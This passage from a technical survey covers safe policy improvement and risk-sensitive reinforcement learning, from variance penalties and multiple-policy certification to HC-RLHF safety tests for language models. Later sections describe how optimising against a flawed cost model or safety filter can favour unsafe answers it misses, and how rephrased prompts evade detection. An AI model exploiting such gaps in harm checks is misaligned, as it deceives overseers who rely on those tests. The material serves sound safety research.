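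One such method replaces each reward r with r − λr² + 2λry, where y is the current average reward per step. With λ = 0.1 and an average of −1 early in training, the reward of 20 for reaching the goal becomes −24, while an ordinary step's reward only changes from −1 to −0.9. The algorithm therefore learns to avoid the goal, as Luo and colleagues saw in their experiments.

### Other measures of risk

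Luo and colleagues propose the *Gini deviation*, which is half the average absolute difference between the returns of two independent runs. The variance is half the average squared difference. Both are 0.21 for policy A, because its returns are all 0 or 1. If returns are rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the variance becomes 2,100, but the Gini deviation becomes 21. It grows in proportion to the returns, so the λ at which B wins stays at 0.48. When λ is no greater than 1, a policy whose returns are lower at every percentile never gets a higher penalised score. In mazes and simulated control tasks, Luo and colleagues' algorithm found policies with high and steady returns where some variance-based methods failed to learn a reasonable policy.

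CVaR ignores unusually high returns, so it suits problems where only bad outcomes matter. But at the 5% level it depends on only one run in twenty, so learning from it is slow. *Exponential utility* averages a curved function of the return, which gives extra weight to low returns. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that it allows step-by-step planning without tracking past rewards. However, its risk-aversion parameter has no direct meaning in terms of variance, and the calculated values can become very large. Research on both continues, for instance in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) and *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026).

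No risk measure can help much if the available policies are about equally risky. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) compared risk-averse and ordinary learning on a task with eight successive assignments. The resulting policies performed almost identically, because risk is hard to control in that task.

### Recent methods that penalise variance

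An *actor-critic* algorithm trains a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of how much reward each action leads to (the critic). Earlier variance-penalised versions added a second critic to estimate the return variance. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) remove the second critic in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*. One of their methods measures how much the first critic's estimates have varied around their running average during training. The other trains ten copies of the critic, each on a random half of the experience, and measures how much their estimates differ.

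They first tested the penalty on a grid with a central zone where rewards are random but no worse on average than elsewhere. A simple version of the first method learned to walk around the zone, which reduced the variance of the returns from about 3,000 to about 500 with little change in the mean.

The second test used a simulated production line for superconducting wire, based on 58,240 measurements from a real one. The goal was a high and consistent *critical current*, the most current the wire can carry without loss. The table shows the results of the first method at different penalty strengths.

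| λ | Mean current (amperes) | Mean return | Standard deviation of return | Average of the worst 10% of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 | 58.8 | 6.8 | 50.8 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 56.6 | 2.5 | 52.6 |
| 1 | 329.3 | 58.0 | 4.2 | 53.4 |

At λ = 0.01, the spread of the returns fell by 63% and the worst runs improved, but the current fell by 6%. A penalty a hundred times stronger left more variation. Panda and colleagues also designed the simulator's noise themselves and made it larger near the limits of the heater's settings. A policy could therefore become steadier just by avoiding those limits, and a real production line may not be so simple.

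Both methods measure instability in the critic's estimates, which is closer to estimation error than to return variance. Return variance can increase this instability, because random rewards keep disturbing the estimates. But with enough data, the ten copies can give similar estimates of an action's average return even if its individual returns vary widely. This may be why the second method did worse on the production line, where a penalty of 0.01 increased the spread from 4.5 to 5.6. The convergence proof requires only that the penalty be bounded, so it does not show that the penalty tracks return variance.

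Kang and Kwon (2026), in *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, learn from a fixed log instead. Their critic estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action. The policy proposes several actions and takes the one with the highest score, an average that gives low returns more weight. In its exact form with a strength of 1, this score is the average return of the worse of two independent runs. For policy A that is 0.7² = 0.49, which equals the mean minus the Gini deviation. The method beat strong alternatives across more than 40 simulated tasks, with the largest gains where runs were long and the returns in the log varied most.

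Kang and Kwon use the penalty to raise success rates, not to satisfy a user who dislikes risk. Their logs mix the behaviour of good and bad policies, so the same action may lead to success in one run and failure in another. They treat inconsistent returns as a warning that an action's high average may be due to luck.

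## Certifying many policies on the same data

The two-step algorithm tests only one policy, so it can miss an improvement when another proposal would have passed the test. The company can instead compute lower bounds for all of its proposals that are likely to be correct simultaneously, and then apply the 2015 rule directly, returning the policy with the highest g among those whose bounds reach the baseline.

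### Bounds that hold for every policy at once

The simplest method, the *Bonferroni correction*, computes a lower bound for each of k policies at error level δ/k. Each bound exceeds its policy's true expected return with probability at most δ/k, so the probability that any of them does is at most k × δ/k = δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that passes is good, and the company can choose among them in any way. The score g can use the whole log, including the data behind the bounds, and the company can even pick g after seeing which policies passed. It only has to fix the list of policies and the type of bound in advance.

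Testing more policies on the same data requires a wider margin. At δ = 0.05, a normal approximation subtracts 1.64 standard errors for one policy, 2.58 for ten and 3.89 for a thousand. The company partly offsets this by testing on the whole log instead of dividing it. Five policies tested on the whole log get the same margin as one policy tested on half of it. But if the company would otherwise have kept four fifths of the log for the test, testing even two policies on the whole log gives a slightly wider margin than testing one on four fifths.

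Testing several policies also gives the company several chances to find an improvement. In the earlier example with a baseline of 0.50, candidate A had an expected return of 0.70 and very noisy weighted returns, while B had an expected return of 0.62 and much less noise. With 1,000 trajectories, 800 of them in the test set, submitting B alone gave an average result of 0.614. Suppose the company instead tests both on all 1,000 trajectories, along with other policies that are too poor to pass, and returns the passing policy with the highest estimate. A can pass only if its estimate is above 0.75, so the company will almost always return A when A passes. The table treats the two tests as independent.

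| Policies tested | Standard errors subtracted | A passes | B passes | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 | 34% | 96% | 0.644 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 15% | 87% | 0.619 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 4% | 65% | 0.583 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 1% | 42% | 0.552 |

Testing every policy beats testing B alone when there are up to about a dozen policies. The comparison favours the single test, because it assumes that the search has already picked B using only 200 trajectories.

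The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case, in which the errors of different policies never coincide. Policies that mostly make the same choices have estimates that are too high or too low together, so a smaller margin is enough. A company can measure this overlap in the log, simulate normally distributed errors with the same correlations, and find the margin that covers the largest error in 95% of simulations. These bounds are approximate because they assume normally distributed estimates.

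### Shortening the list with the same data

*SNPL* deals with lists of thousands of policies, for which the Bonferroni margin can be too wide to certify any policy. It uses the log to choose a shortlist, then corrects the bounds to account for that selection.

The method separates *goal* outcomes, which the company wants to increase, from *guardrail* outcomes, which must not get much worse. In its main example, a technology company decides which users should receive text messages. The goal is to keep more users, and the cost of the messages is a guardrail. If V_j(π) is the average of outcome j under policy π, and π₀ is the existing policy, the requirement is

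$$\Pr\big(V_j(\pi)<(1+w_j)\,V_j(\pi_0)\ \text{for some guardrail } j\big)\le\delta$$

A weight w_j of −0.1 allows a 10% fall. The estimated goal outcome serves as g, so the guarantee does not cover the goal unless the company also lists it as a guardrail.

The procedure that chooses the shortlist must be *stable*. A randomised procedure is ε-stable if changing one observation in the log multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. SNPL adds random noise to each policy's lowest guardrail bound and to the threshold of zero. It then goes through the list, keeps the policies whose noisy bound is above the noisy threshold, and stops when the shortlist is full. Keeping the ten policies with the highest bounds would not be stable, because one observation could swap the tenth and eleventh.

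It then recomputes the bounds for the shortlisted policies at a stricter error level:

$$\delta'=(\delta-\beta)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\kappa^2}{2}-\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2}}\Big),\qquad \kappa=\varepsilon\sqrt n$$

Here β can be any number between 0 and δ. On a fresh log, the argument for a single test would limit the error probability to δ′. Because of stability, reusing the old log multiplies this probability by at most the inverse of the exponential factor and adds at most β, so the total is at most δ. In the experiments δ and κ were both 0.1, so the best β gives a δ′ of about 0.081. Raising κ to 0.5 would lower δ′ to about 0.035.

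Among the shortlisted policies that clear every guardrail, SNPL returns the one with the highest estimated goal outcome. Using any other score g for this final choice would be just as safe, because the bounds cover the whole shortlist. A score used to draw up the shortlist would need added noise to keep the shortlisting stable.

The text-message experiment had 2,949 policies and two guardrails, which required that user retention not fall and that costs rise by at most 50%. A Bonferroni correction for all these comparisons subtracts about 4.1 standard errors, compared with about 2.65 for a shortlist of ten. With exact bounds and 12,000 observations, SNPL found an improvement in 99% of 300 simulated runs, while the best alternative found one in 34%. SNPL's average gain in retention was also 150% larger. With approximate bounds, SNPL's advantage was smaller, and at 4,000 observations Bonferroni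 had the larger average gain.

SNPL never returned a policy that broke a guardrail. Data splitting, with three quarters of the data used for the search, had an error rate of 44% in one small-sample setting with approximate bounds. That rate counts only the runs that returned a policy, so it could exceed 10% even with a valid test.

The results reversed in a synthetic problem with 1,000 observations and larger effects relative to the noise. The table shows the share of runs in which each method found an improvement and the average gain in the goal outcome.

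| Method | 2,500 policies: found | Gain | 500 policies: found | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 25% for the search | 51% | 0.051 | 47% | 0.046 |
| Bonferroni | 54% | 0.036 | 63% | 0.050 |
| SNPL | 20% | 0.024 | 19% | 0.021 |

SNPL's settings were chosen for weak signals, but its added noise may explain the results more specifically. With 12,000 observations and a shortlist of ten, its formulas add noise with an average size of at least 29 to bounds on outcomes that lie between 0 and 1. This noise is much larger than any difference between policies, so the shortlist is close to a random draw. That would explain why SNPL found improvements in about a fifth of the synthetic runs however long the list was. It would also explain the success with text messages. Most of the 1.2 million observations had already been used to build the 2,949 policies, so ten chosen at random probably included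 a good one. A company might do as well by drawing ten policies at random before looking at the test data and applying a Bonferroni correction to those ten. SNPL does not compare its method with this one.

### Choosing the number of samples

Simultaneous bounds work better for a short list of related policies. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* studies how to choose N in *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and a separate scoring model picks the one it rates highest. Each N is a policy, and N = 1 is the model's ordinary behaviour. A larger N always raises the score, but it can lower the share of correct answers if the scoring model makes mistakes. The company has a log with one graded answer per question and wants to choose among nine values of N from 1 to 256.

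Importance weights normally require the probability of each answer, which companies that sell access to language models often don't disclose. Here the weight depends only on the answer's rank. If a logged answer scores higher than a fraction F of the model's other answers to the same question, and ties are negligible, its weight is

$$w=N\,F^{\,N-1}$$

The company can estimate F by generating more answers, without grading them. With N = 4, the highest-scoring answer has a weight of 4 and a median answer has a weight of 0.5. With N = 256, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of about 20, but one at the 95th percentile has a weight of 0.0005. The effective sample size in the experiment fell from 3,973 questions at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256.

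The paper compares two rules, both of which can use a doubly robust estimate. The *value-maximising* rule picks the N with the highest estimated reward. The *no-harm* rule, which the paper calls Safe Improvement, computes simultaneous lower bounds on the improvement over N = 1. It picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. When all the bounds are correct, any N with a positive bound improves on N = 1, so the rule does harm with probability at most δ in large samples.

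The experiments used school mathematics problems, three language models and two scoring models, with δ = 0.05. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to N = 1, in percentage points, and the share of 100 repetitions in which accuracy fell.

| Language model, scoring model | Value-maximising: gain | Harm | No-harm: gain | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, OASST | 4.51 | 0% | 3.98 | 0% |
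| Llama, OASST | −0.09 | 53% | −0.05 | 12% |
| Qwen, OASST | −0.82 | 73% | −0.19 | 14% |
| Gemma, Skywork | 22.91 | 0% | 20.57 | 0% |
| Llama, Skywork | 15.07 | 0% | 14.12 | 0% |
| Qwen, Skywork | 2.91 | 0% | 2.23 | 0% |

For Qwen with the OASST scoring model, N = 1 was the best choice, but the value-maximising rule usually chose a larger N. The no-harm rule prevented most of these mistakes, but its harm rates of 12% and 14% were still above 5%, probably mainly because its bounds are approximate. At N = 256, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time for Llama and 85% for Qwen with this scoring model. Adding N = 512 to the list roughly doubled the harm rates. Some of Llama's harm may be due to the particular 1,319 test questions used, since an average loss of 0.05 points amounts to less than one question.

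Using importance sampling instead of the doubly robust estimate reduced the harm rates to 0% and 1%, but it also lost more of the gain where a larger N helped. For Qwen with Skywork, the no-harm rule gained 0.38 points instead of 2.23.

Unlike the value-maximising rule, the no-harm rule requires a positive bound and ranks values of N by the bound instead of the estimate. The guarantee depends only on the requirement, so a company could choose the value of N with the highest estimate among those with positive bounds and have the same protection. This might recover some of the gain that the no-harm rule lost with the Skywork scoring model, but the experiments did not test this.

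### Limiting the share of bad policies

Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, test many candidates so that they can run several at once. Data from varied policies make it easier to certify different kinds of candidates in the next round, whereas data from one policy make it easier to certify candidates that resemble it.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* can test many candidate policies on the same held-out data. Each candidate has a p-value, the lowest error level at which it would pass a test on its own. The procedure sorts the k p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iδ/k, and passes the first i candidates. Suppose that ten of 20 candidates have a p-value of 0.02 and the rest have much higher ones. At δ = 0.05, the tenth threshold is 0.025, so all ten pass. The Bonferroni correction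 requires a p-value of at most 0.0025, so it would pass none of them.

The guarantee is weaker in return, because the procedure limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of bad policies among those that pass. This suits Cohen and colleagues, who divide the next round's trajectories equally among the passing policies, so on average at most 5% of those trajectories come from bad policies.

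The guarantee is not enough for a company that uses g to pick one of the passing policies. Suppose that 50 of 100 candidates are clearly good, the other 50 are just below the baseline, and the tests are independent. On average, only about 2.5% of the passing policies are bad, so a company that picks one at random gets a bad policy about 2.5% of the time. But there is a more than 70% chance that at least one bad policy passes, and a company whose g ranks the bad policies highest will then pick a bad one. With the Bonferroni correction, the chance of picking a bad policy in this example is at most 2.5% for any g.

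In three simulated tasks, Cohen and colleagues found that the rate of wrongly certified policies was well below 5%. In a small grid world, their method took an average of 16 rounds to certify an optimal policy, compared with 22 for a version that tested one candidate per round. Their method succeeded in all 50 runs, while the single-candidate version failed in five.

### When the objective is part of the proof

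All the methods so far check a policy after g has ranked it, or at least separately from the ranking. Other methods have no such check, and their guarantee depends on what the search maximises.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced the best-known example, SPIBB. It counts how often each action appears in the log in each situation. If the count is below a threshold N_min, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the old one. Suppose the old policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third appears fewer than N_min times. SPIBB keeps the 0.2 and moves the remaining 0.8 to whichever of the first two actions looks better. Among the policies that obey this restriction, it chooses the one with the highest expected return in M̂, a model of the environment estimated from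 the log.

Rearranged, their theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\rho(\pi')-\rho(\pi_b)\;\ge\;\underbrace{\rho(\pi',\hat M)-\rho(\pi_b,\hat M)}_{\text{gain in the model}}\;-\;\underbrace{\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\min}}\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}}_{\text{allowance for model error}}$$

where π_b is the old policy, V_max is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions. (The original theorem has the logarithm outside the square root. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, restate it in this form.)

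The old policy satisfies its own restriction, so the search includes it. The chosen policy has the highest return in the model, so its gain over the old policy in the model cannot be negative. The new policy can therefore be worse than the old one by at most the allowance for model error. *More for Less* (2023) relies on the same fact when it drops the gain from the formula to calculate how much data SPIBB needs.

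This step fails under a different objective. Suppose the old policy's returns in the model have a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.20, while another permitted policy always returns 0.45. With λ = 1, the mean-variance score is 0.35 for the old policy and 0.45 for the other, so a search using this score would prefer the other policy, although its expected return in the model is 0.10 lower. Even with unlimited data, which would make the model exact, the company would switch to a policy with a lower expected return. To use the mean-variance score in SPIBB, the company could further restrict the search to policies whose expected return in the model is at least the old policy's. The gain in the model would again be at least zero, and the allowance would still apply because it doesn't depend on which permitted policy the search picks.

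Like the Bonferroni correction, the theorem covers many policies at once, but it can cover infinitely many because it bounds the errors in the model rather than those in each policy's estimate. The amount of data it needs depends on the number of situations and is very large. One of Laroche and colleagues' experiments uses a grid with 25 squares, four moves, a largest return of 1 and γ = 0.95. At δ = 0.05 and N_min = 20, the allowance for model error is about 128, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 would take about 33 million examples of every move on every square.

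The evidence that SPIBB is safe at practical thresholds therefore comes from experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random logs per setting and averaged the results of the worst 1%. On the grid, SPIBB stayed at or above the old policy's performance, except with a low threshold and only ten trajectories. Maximising return in the model without the restriction often produced terrible policies, even from large logs, because the old policy took some actions so rarely that the model had only one or two examples of them. The 2015 algorithm was nearly safe but improved less. When the old policy was poor and the logs were small, SPIBB was too cautious and unrestricted learning did better.

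Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can reduce the probability of a rare action but not increase it. The variant has no safety proof, but it was usually safer than the original and performed better. A likely reason is that the old policy favoured good actions, so the ones it rarely took were mostly bad. The advantage disappeared when a random policy collected the data.

SPIBB also requires the old policy's probabilities. Simão and colleagues replace them with the frequencies in the log and prove a similar guarantee with an extra allowance for the estimation error.

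Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, move the comparison with the old policy out of the objective. Their method allows an action only if the log contains enough examples of it and its estimated value is at least the old policy's average in that situation. If no action qualifies, it uses the old policy. If the estimated values were exact, any policy built from qualifying actions would be at least as good as the old one, no matter how the search ranked them. Because the estimates are not exact, a guarantee still has to allow for their errors. Sharma and colleagues report bounds that do not grow with the number of situations or actions.

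### Maximising the worst-case improvement

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, make the objective itself a measure of safety. They start with a set Ξ of models that are close enough to the estimated one to be plausible, and choose the policy with the largest improvement in the least favourable model:

$$\pi'\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\big[\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_b,\xi)\big]$$

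If the true environment is in Ξ, the proof takes one line:

$$\rho(\pi')-\rho(\pi_b)\;\ge\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\big[\rho(\pi',\xi)-\rho(\pi_b,\xi)\big]\;\ge\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\big[\rho(\pi_b,\xi)-\rho(\pi_b,\xi)\big]=0$$

The first inequality holds because the true improvement is at least the worst one in Ξ. The second holds because π′ has the highest score and the old policy, which scores zero, was also available. If the company chose π′ by another g, such as the return in the estimated model, the second inequality could fail and π′ could be worse than the old policy.

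This objective can certify policies that a standard test rejects. Suppose the old policy earns 0.4 if demand is low and 0.6 if it is high, while a new policy earns 0.5 if demand is low and 0.7 if it is high. A standard test compares the new policy's worst case, 0.5, with the old policy's best case, 0.6, and rejects the new policy even though it earns 0.1 more at either level of demand. Petrik and colleagues point out that even the old policy can fail the standard test against itself.

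The best policy may also have to choose actions at random. In one of their examples, action 1 improves on the old policy by 1 in the first plausible model and by 0 in the second, while action 2 does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing each half the time guarantees an improvement of 0.5 on average, whichever model is true.

Finding the best policy for this objective is NP-hard. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that assumes the model is exact for the old policy's actions. The old policy's return is then the same in every plausible model, so the problem reduces to maximising the new policy's worst-case return, which a computer can do efficiently. If that assumption is wrong, the true environment may lie outside the reduced set of models, and the first inequality no longer holds.

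In principle, a company could use any g if it ranked only the policies whose worst-case improvement is at least zero. The first inequality would then be enough to prove safety. Laroche and colleagues began with a similar problem, using the return in the estimated model as the score and allowing a small shortfall, before simplifying it into SPIBB. But this constraint is hard to check. Petrik and colleagues prove that even calculating the worst-case improvement of a single given policy is NP-hard.

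## Language models trained on one score and tested on another

In most of the methods above, the company uses the return both to rank policies and to decide which are acceptable. Developers of language models often need two measures, because they want answers to be both helpful and harmless. These goals can conflict, as when a user asks for help with something dangerous. HC-RLHF, the method of Chittepu and colleagues mentioned earlier, adapts the two-step algorithm by training a model to be helpful and then testing it for harm. The policy is the language model, the situation is a prompt, and the action is a whole answer, so each run has one step.

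### Learned scores for helpfulness and harm

A website can count clicks, but no such record exists of how helpful an answer was. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) therefore learns a score from people's comparisons. People choose the more helpful of two answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* r(x, y) learns to predict their choices. It assumes that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

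$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%.

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, also trains a *cost model* C(x, y) on people's choices of which answer is more harmful. It then trains the language model to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero. It does not guarantee that the finished model meets this limit; HC-RLHF adds that guarantee.

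### Training and testing

HC-RLHF sets some prompts aside for the test. On the rest, it maximises the average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the initial model, under the constraint

$$\hat{E}[C]+K\,\hat{S}[C]\le\tau,\qquad K=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,m-1}}{\sqrt m}$$

Ê[C] and Ŝ[C] are the average and standard deviation of the costs of the model's current answers, and τ is the highest acceptable average cost. B is the number of answers in a training batch, and m is the number of test prompts. The first term of K allows for noise in the batch, and the second is the doubled margin from the Seldonian tutorial.

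The trained model then answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. HC-RLHF returns the trained model only if the average cost of its answers plus the t-test margin is at most τ.

The training constraint is much stricter than the test. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the test adds about 0.02 standard deviations to the average cost. Chittepu and colleagues trained on four processors with 32 answers each, so K is about 0.5 if B counts all 128 answers and nearly 1 if B counts only the 32 on one processor. The training margin is therefore at least 24 times as wide as the test's, which may explain why every candidate passed in the 30 repeated runs described earlier.

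Most of K depends on the batch size, so K hardly shrinks as the dataset grows. The constraint therefore works much like a penalty on return variance. It favours models whose harm scores are low and vary little.

### Helpfulness and harm in the experiments

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, using the same kind of preference data as Safe RLHF. The 30 repeated runs used only the smallest model, with 1,000 training examples each. For the two larger models, the researchers used GPT-4o mini to compare answers from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF. The table shows how often HC-RLHF won, tied and lost.

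| Judged on | LLaMA3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55% / 15% / 30% | 57% / 14% / 29% |
| Harmlessness | 46% / 25% / 29% | 49% / 18% / 33% |
| Overall, on safety-related prompts | 28% / 55% / 17% | 35% / 45% / 20% |

The first two rows use 100 prompts each. If the methods were equally good, a gap in helpfulness this large would appear less than 1% of the time, and a gap in harmlessness this large between 5% and 10% of the time. Each comparison used one trained model per method, so it does not show how much results vary between training runs. Against the models before RLHF, HC-RLHF won 72% to 87% of the comparisons.

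The advantage in helpfulness is surprising because a stricter cost limit cannot raise the highest average reward a model could reach. The advantage probably comes from differences in how well the training worked.

Another experiment varied the limit, using 72,000 training examples and one LLaMA model for each method and limit. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one trial per limit cannot establish a failure rate.

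### The general Seldonian form

HC-RLHF follows a general form that Thomas and colleagues set out in their 2019 article on preventing undesirable behaviour:

$$\arg\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\;f(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr\big(g_i(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

Here a is a learning algorithm, and a(D) is what it returns from the data D. The objective f measures how useful the algorithm is. Each g_i measures one kind of undesirable behaviour, is positive when that behaviour is unacceptable, and has its own error level δ_i. The letter g had a different meaning in the 2015 selection rule.

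| Seldonian notation | 2015 selection rule | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Objective f | Expected return, estimated by the score g | Average learned reward |
| Constraint g ≤ 0 | ρ₋ − ρ(π) ≤ 0 | Average learned cost − τ ≤ 0 |
| Data D | Logged trajectories | Prompts |

In the 2015 rule, the only undesirable behaviour is a low expected return. The general form lets the user define undesirable behaviour separately from the objective. In one example, algorithms predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. The objective is accuracy, and the constraint limits the difference between the average prediction errors for men and women to 0.05 grade points. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* reports that standard methods produced a difference of about 0.3 points, to the disadvantage of women. The Seldonian algorithms kept the difference within the limit.

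The user doesn't have to know what causes the undesirable behaviour. In the diabetes example, a doctor can mark the blood-sugar records that show dangerously low levels, and the algorithm tests whether a new treatment policy would make such levels more common. But Thomas and colleagues say the framework does not address harms the user never considered.

Because it uses the t-test, HC-RLHF is only *quasi-Seldonian*, their term for what the 2015 paper calls semi-safe.

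### When the cost model is wrong

In the advertising case, the company observes clicks directly, but only under its old policy, so it needs importance weights to test a new one. With HC-RLHF, the developer can run the candidate itself on the test prompts, which avoids the weights and their variance. But nobody observes the harm, so the developer relies on a model's prediction of it. The same trade-off arose with the model-based estimates of return, which had low variance but carried over any error in the model.

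The test uses the cost model but not the reward model, so an error in the reward model can make the chosen language model less helpful without invalidating the test. But if the cost model scores convincing but dangerous medical advice as harmless, the average cost measured in the test will be wrong, and a larger test set will only narrow the margin of error around it.

Splitting the data does not solve this problem, because the same cost model scores the answers to both the training and the test prompts. A held-out test exposes a candidate that did well on the training prompts by luck. But training can also produce answers whose harm the cost model does not detect, and the test will not detect it either.

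*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) demonstrates a similar effect in best-of-N sampling, without any training. A safety filter removes the answers it judges unsafe before a reward model picks the best of up to 256. As the number of answers grew, the reward rose but the chosen answers became less safe, mainly because unsafe answers that the filter had missed increasingly outscored the safe ones. Choosing by reward can therefore favour the unsafe answers that a flawed test of harm misses, although an error in the reward model cannot invalidate a correct test.

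The meaning of the limit τ also depends on the cost model. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every cost would fit people's comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a fail. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms that raise the costs of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so its training does not tie an average cost of zero to any particular level of harm. The comparison with Safe RLHF is still fair because both methods used the same cost model, but a developer would need to examine labelled answers to learn what a limit of 0 or −9 means.

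Some methods have guarantees that hold only when the scores are accurate or that cover only the training process. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that its method may no longer find the best answer when the reward and cost models contain errors. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves that training under safety constraints converges to the best solution, or close to it for practical models. Neither result bounds the harm that a cost model does not detect.

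### Correcting the test with human labels

A developer can measure the errors of an automatic judge and allow for them in the test. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine a small set of answers labelled by people with a large set labelled by a language model. They test the share of unacceptable answers instead of an average cost. If the judge flags a share T of the harmful answers and a share F of the harmless ones, a limit h on truly harmful answers corresponds to a limit on flagged answers of

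$$h'=F+(T-F)\,h$$

Suppose the judge misses half of the harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If 8% of a model's answers are harmful, the judge flags only 4% of its answers, so the model passes an uncorrected limit of 5%. It fails the corrected limit of 2.5%. The test also needs a margin because T and F are estimates. With 10,000 judged answers and 100 harmful answers in the human-labelled set, the limit falls to about 2.0% at an error level of 5%. Most of this margin comes from the small number of human labels.

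Feng and colleagues tried the method on two datasets of offensive comments and on answers from the language model Alpaca-7B. The rate of wrong certifications stayed within the 5% target. With an accurate judge, the method certified good models more often than a test that used only the human labels, but with a poor judge it could do worse. Their theorem guarantees the error level only up to an allowance that shrinks as the samples grow.

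If a candidate was trained against a cost model, the human labels should cover the candidate's own answers, because a judge might catch 80% of the harmful answers from an ordinary model but far fewer from one whose training favoured answers that the judge accepts. The developer should also choose the judge on separate data, since picking the judge with the most favourable test result would bring back the multiple comparisons problem.

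### Averages and rare harms

Even with an accurate cost model, a limit on the average cost can allow rare disasters, just as a limit on the average return can. If 95% of a model's answers have a cost of −5 and the other 5% have a cost of +20, the average is −3.75, which meets a limit of zero. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports that safety training reduced a Qwen model's average harmfulness score from 0.430 to 0.350, but a measure of its most harmful answers rose from 0.707 to 0.738.

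*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the initial model. Ideally, the cost would be no higher at any percentile. But the training constraint adds up the improvements and ignores percentiles that get worse. If the initial model's answers all had a cost of 0, the model in the example would have a total improvement of 4.75, and the answers with a cost of +20 would not count against it. A version that gives more weight to the highest percentiles reduces this problem. In the paper's experiments, the method made answers less harmful than Safe RLHF did, including on prompts unlike those used in training.

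A simpler change would be to test how often an answer's cost exceeds a limit. If none of 4,000 test answers exceeded it, the developer could conclude with 90% confidence that fewer than 0.06% of answers do.

This conclusion would apply only to prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and a prompt that was rare in the test can become common once someone finds that it works. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) examines individual prompts instead. Harmful answers are so rare in well-trained models that ordinary sampling usually finds none and gives a lower bound of zero on their probability. The paper's method steers the model towards harmful answers and calculates a valid lower bound above zero. Such a bound can prove that a model exceeds a strict limit, but certifying that the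 model stays within the limit would require an upper bound.

### Adjusting a policy instead of rejecting it

HC-RLHF either returns the trained model or rejects it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, move the new policy back towards a safe one until the risk is acceptable. They limit how much likelier the new policy can make any action:

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid x)\big)$$

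The symbol ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. In the single-step advertising case, the old policy shows advertisement b to 20% of visitors and the new one shows it to 90%. The results below treat the old policy as the safe one.

| β | Share of visitors shown b | Clicks per 1,000 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 20% | 24 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30 |
| 1 | 67% | 33 |
| 2 | 80% | 36 |
| 4.5 | 90% | 38 |

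To choose β, the method uses importance weights to estimate the losses that each adjusted policy would cause, based on data from the safe policy and any later ones. A loss could be 1 for a broken safety rule and 0 otherwise. The method starts with a small β and raises it as long as

$$\sum_i\tilde w_i\,\ell_i+\tilde w_{\max}B\le\alpha$$

Here ℓ_i is an observed loss, w̃_i is its weight, and α is the acceptable average loss. The last term on the left covers the case where the next action causes the largest possible loss, B. The search stops at the first β that breaks the condition and uses the previous β.

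This guarantees that the expected loss, averaged over possible calibration data as well as future actions, is at most α plus an allowance for instability. The allowance is small if replacing one observation would hardly change β.

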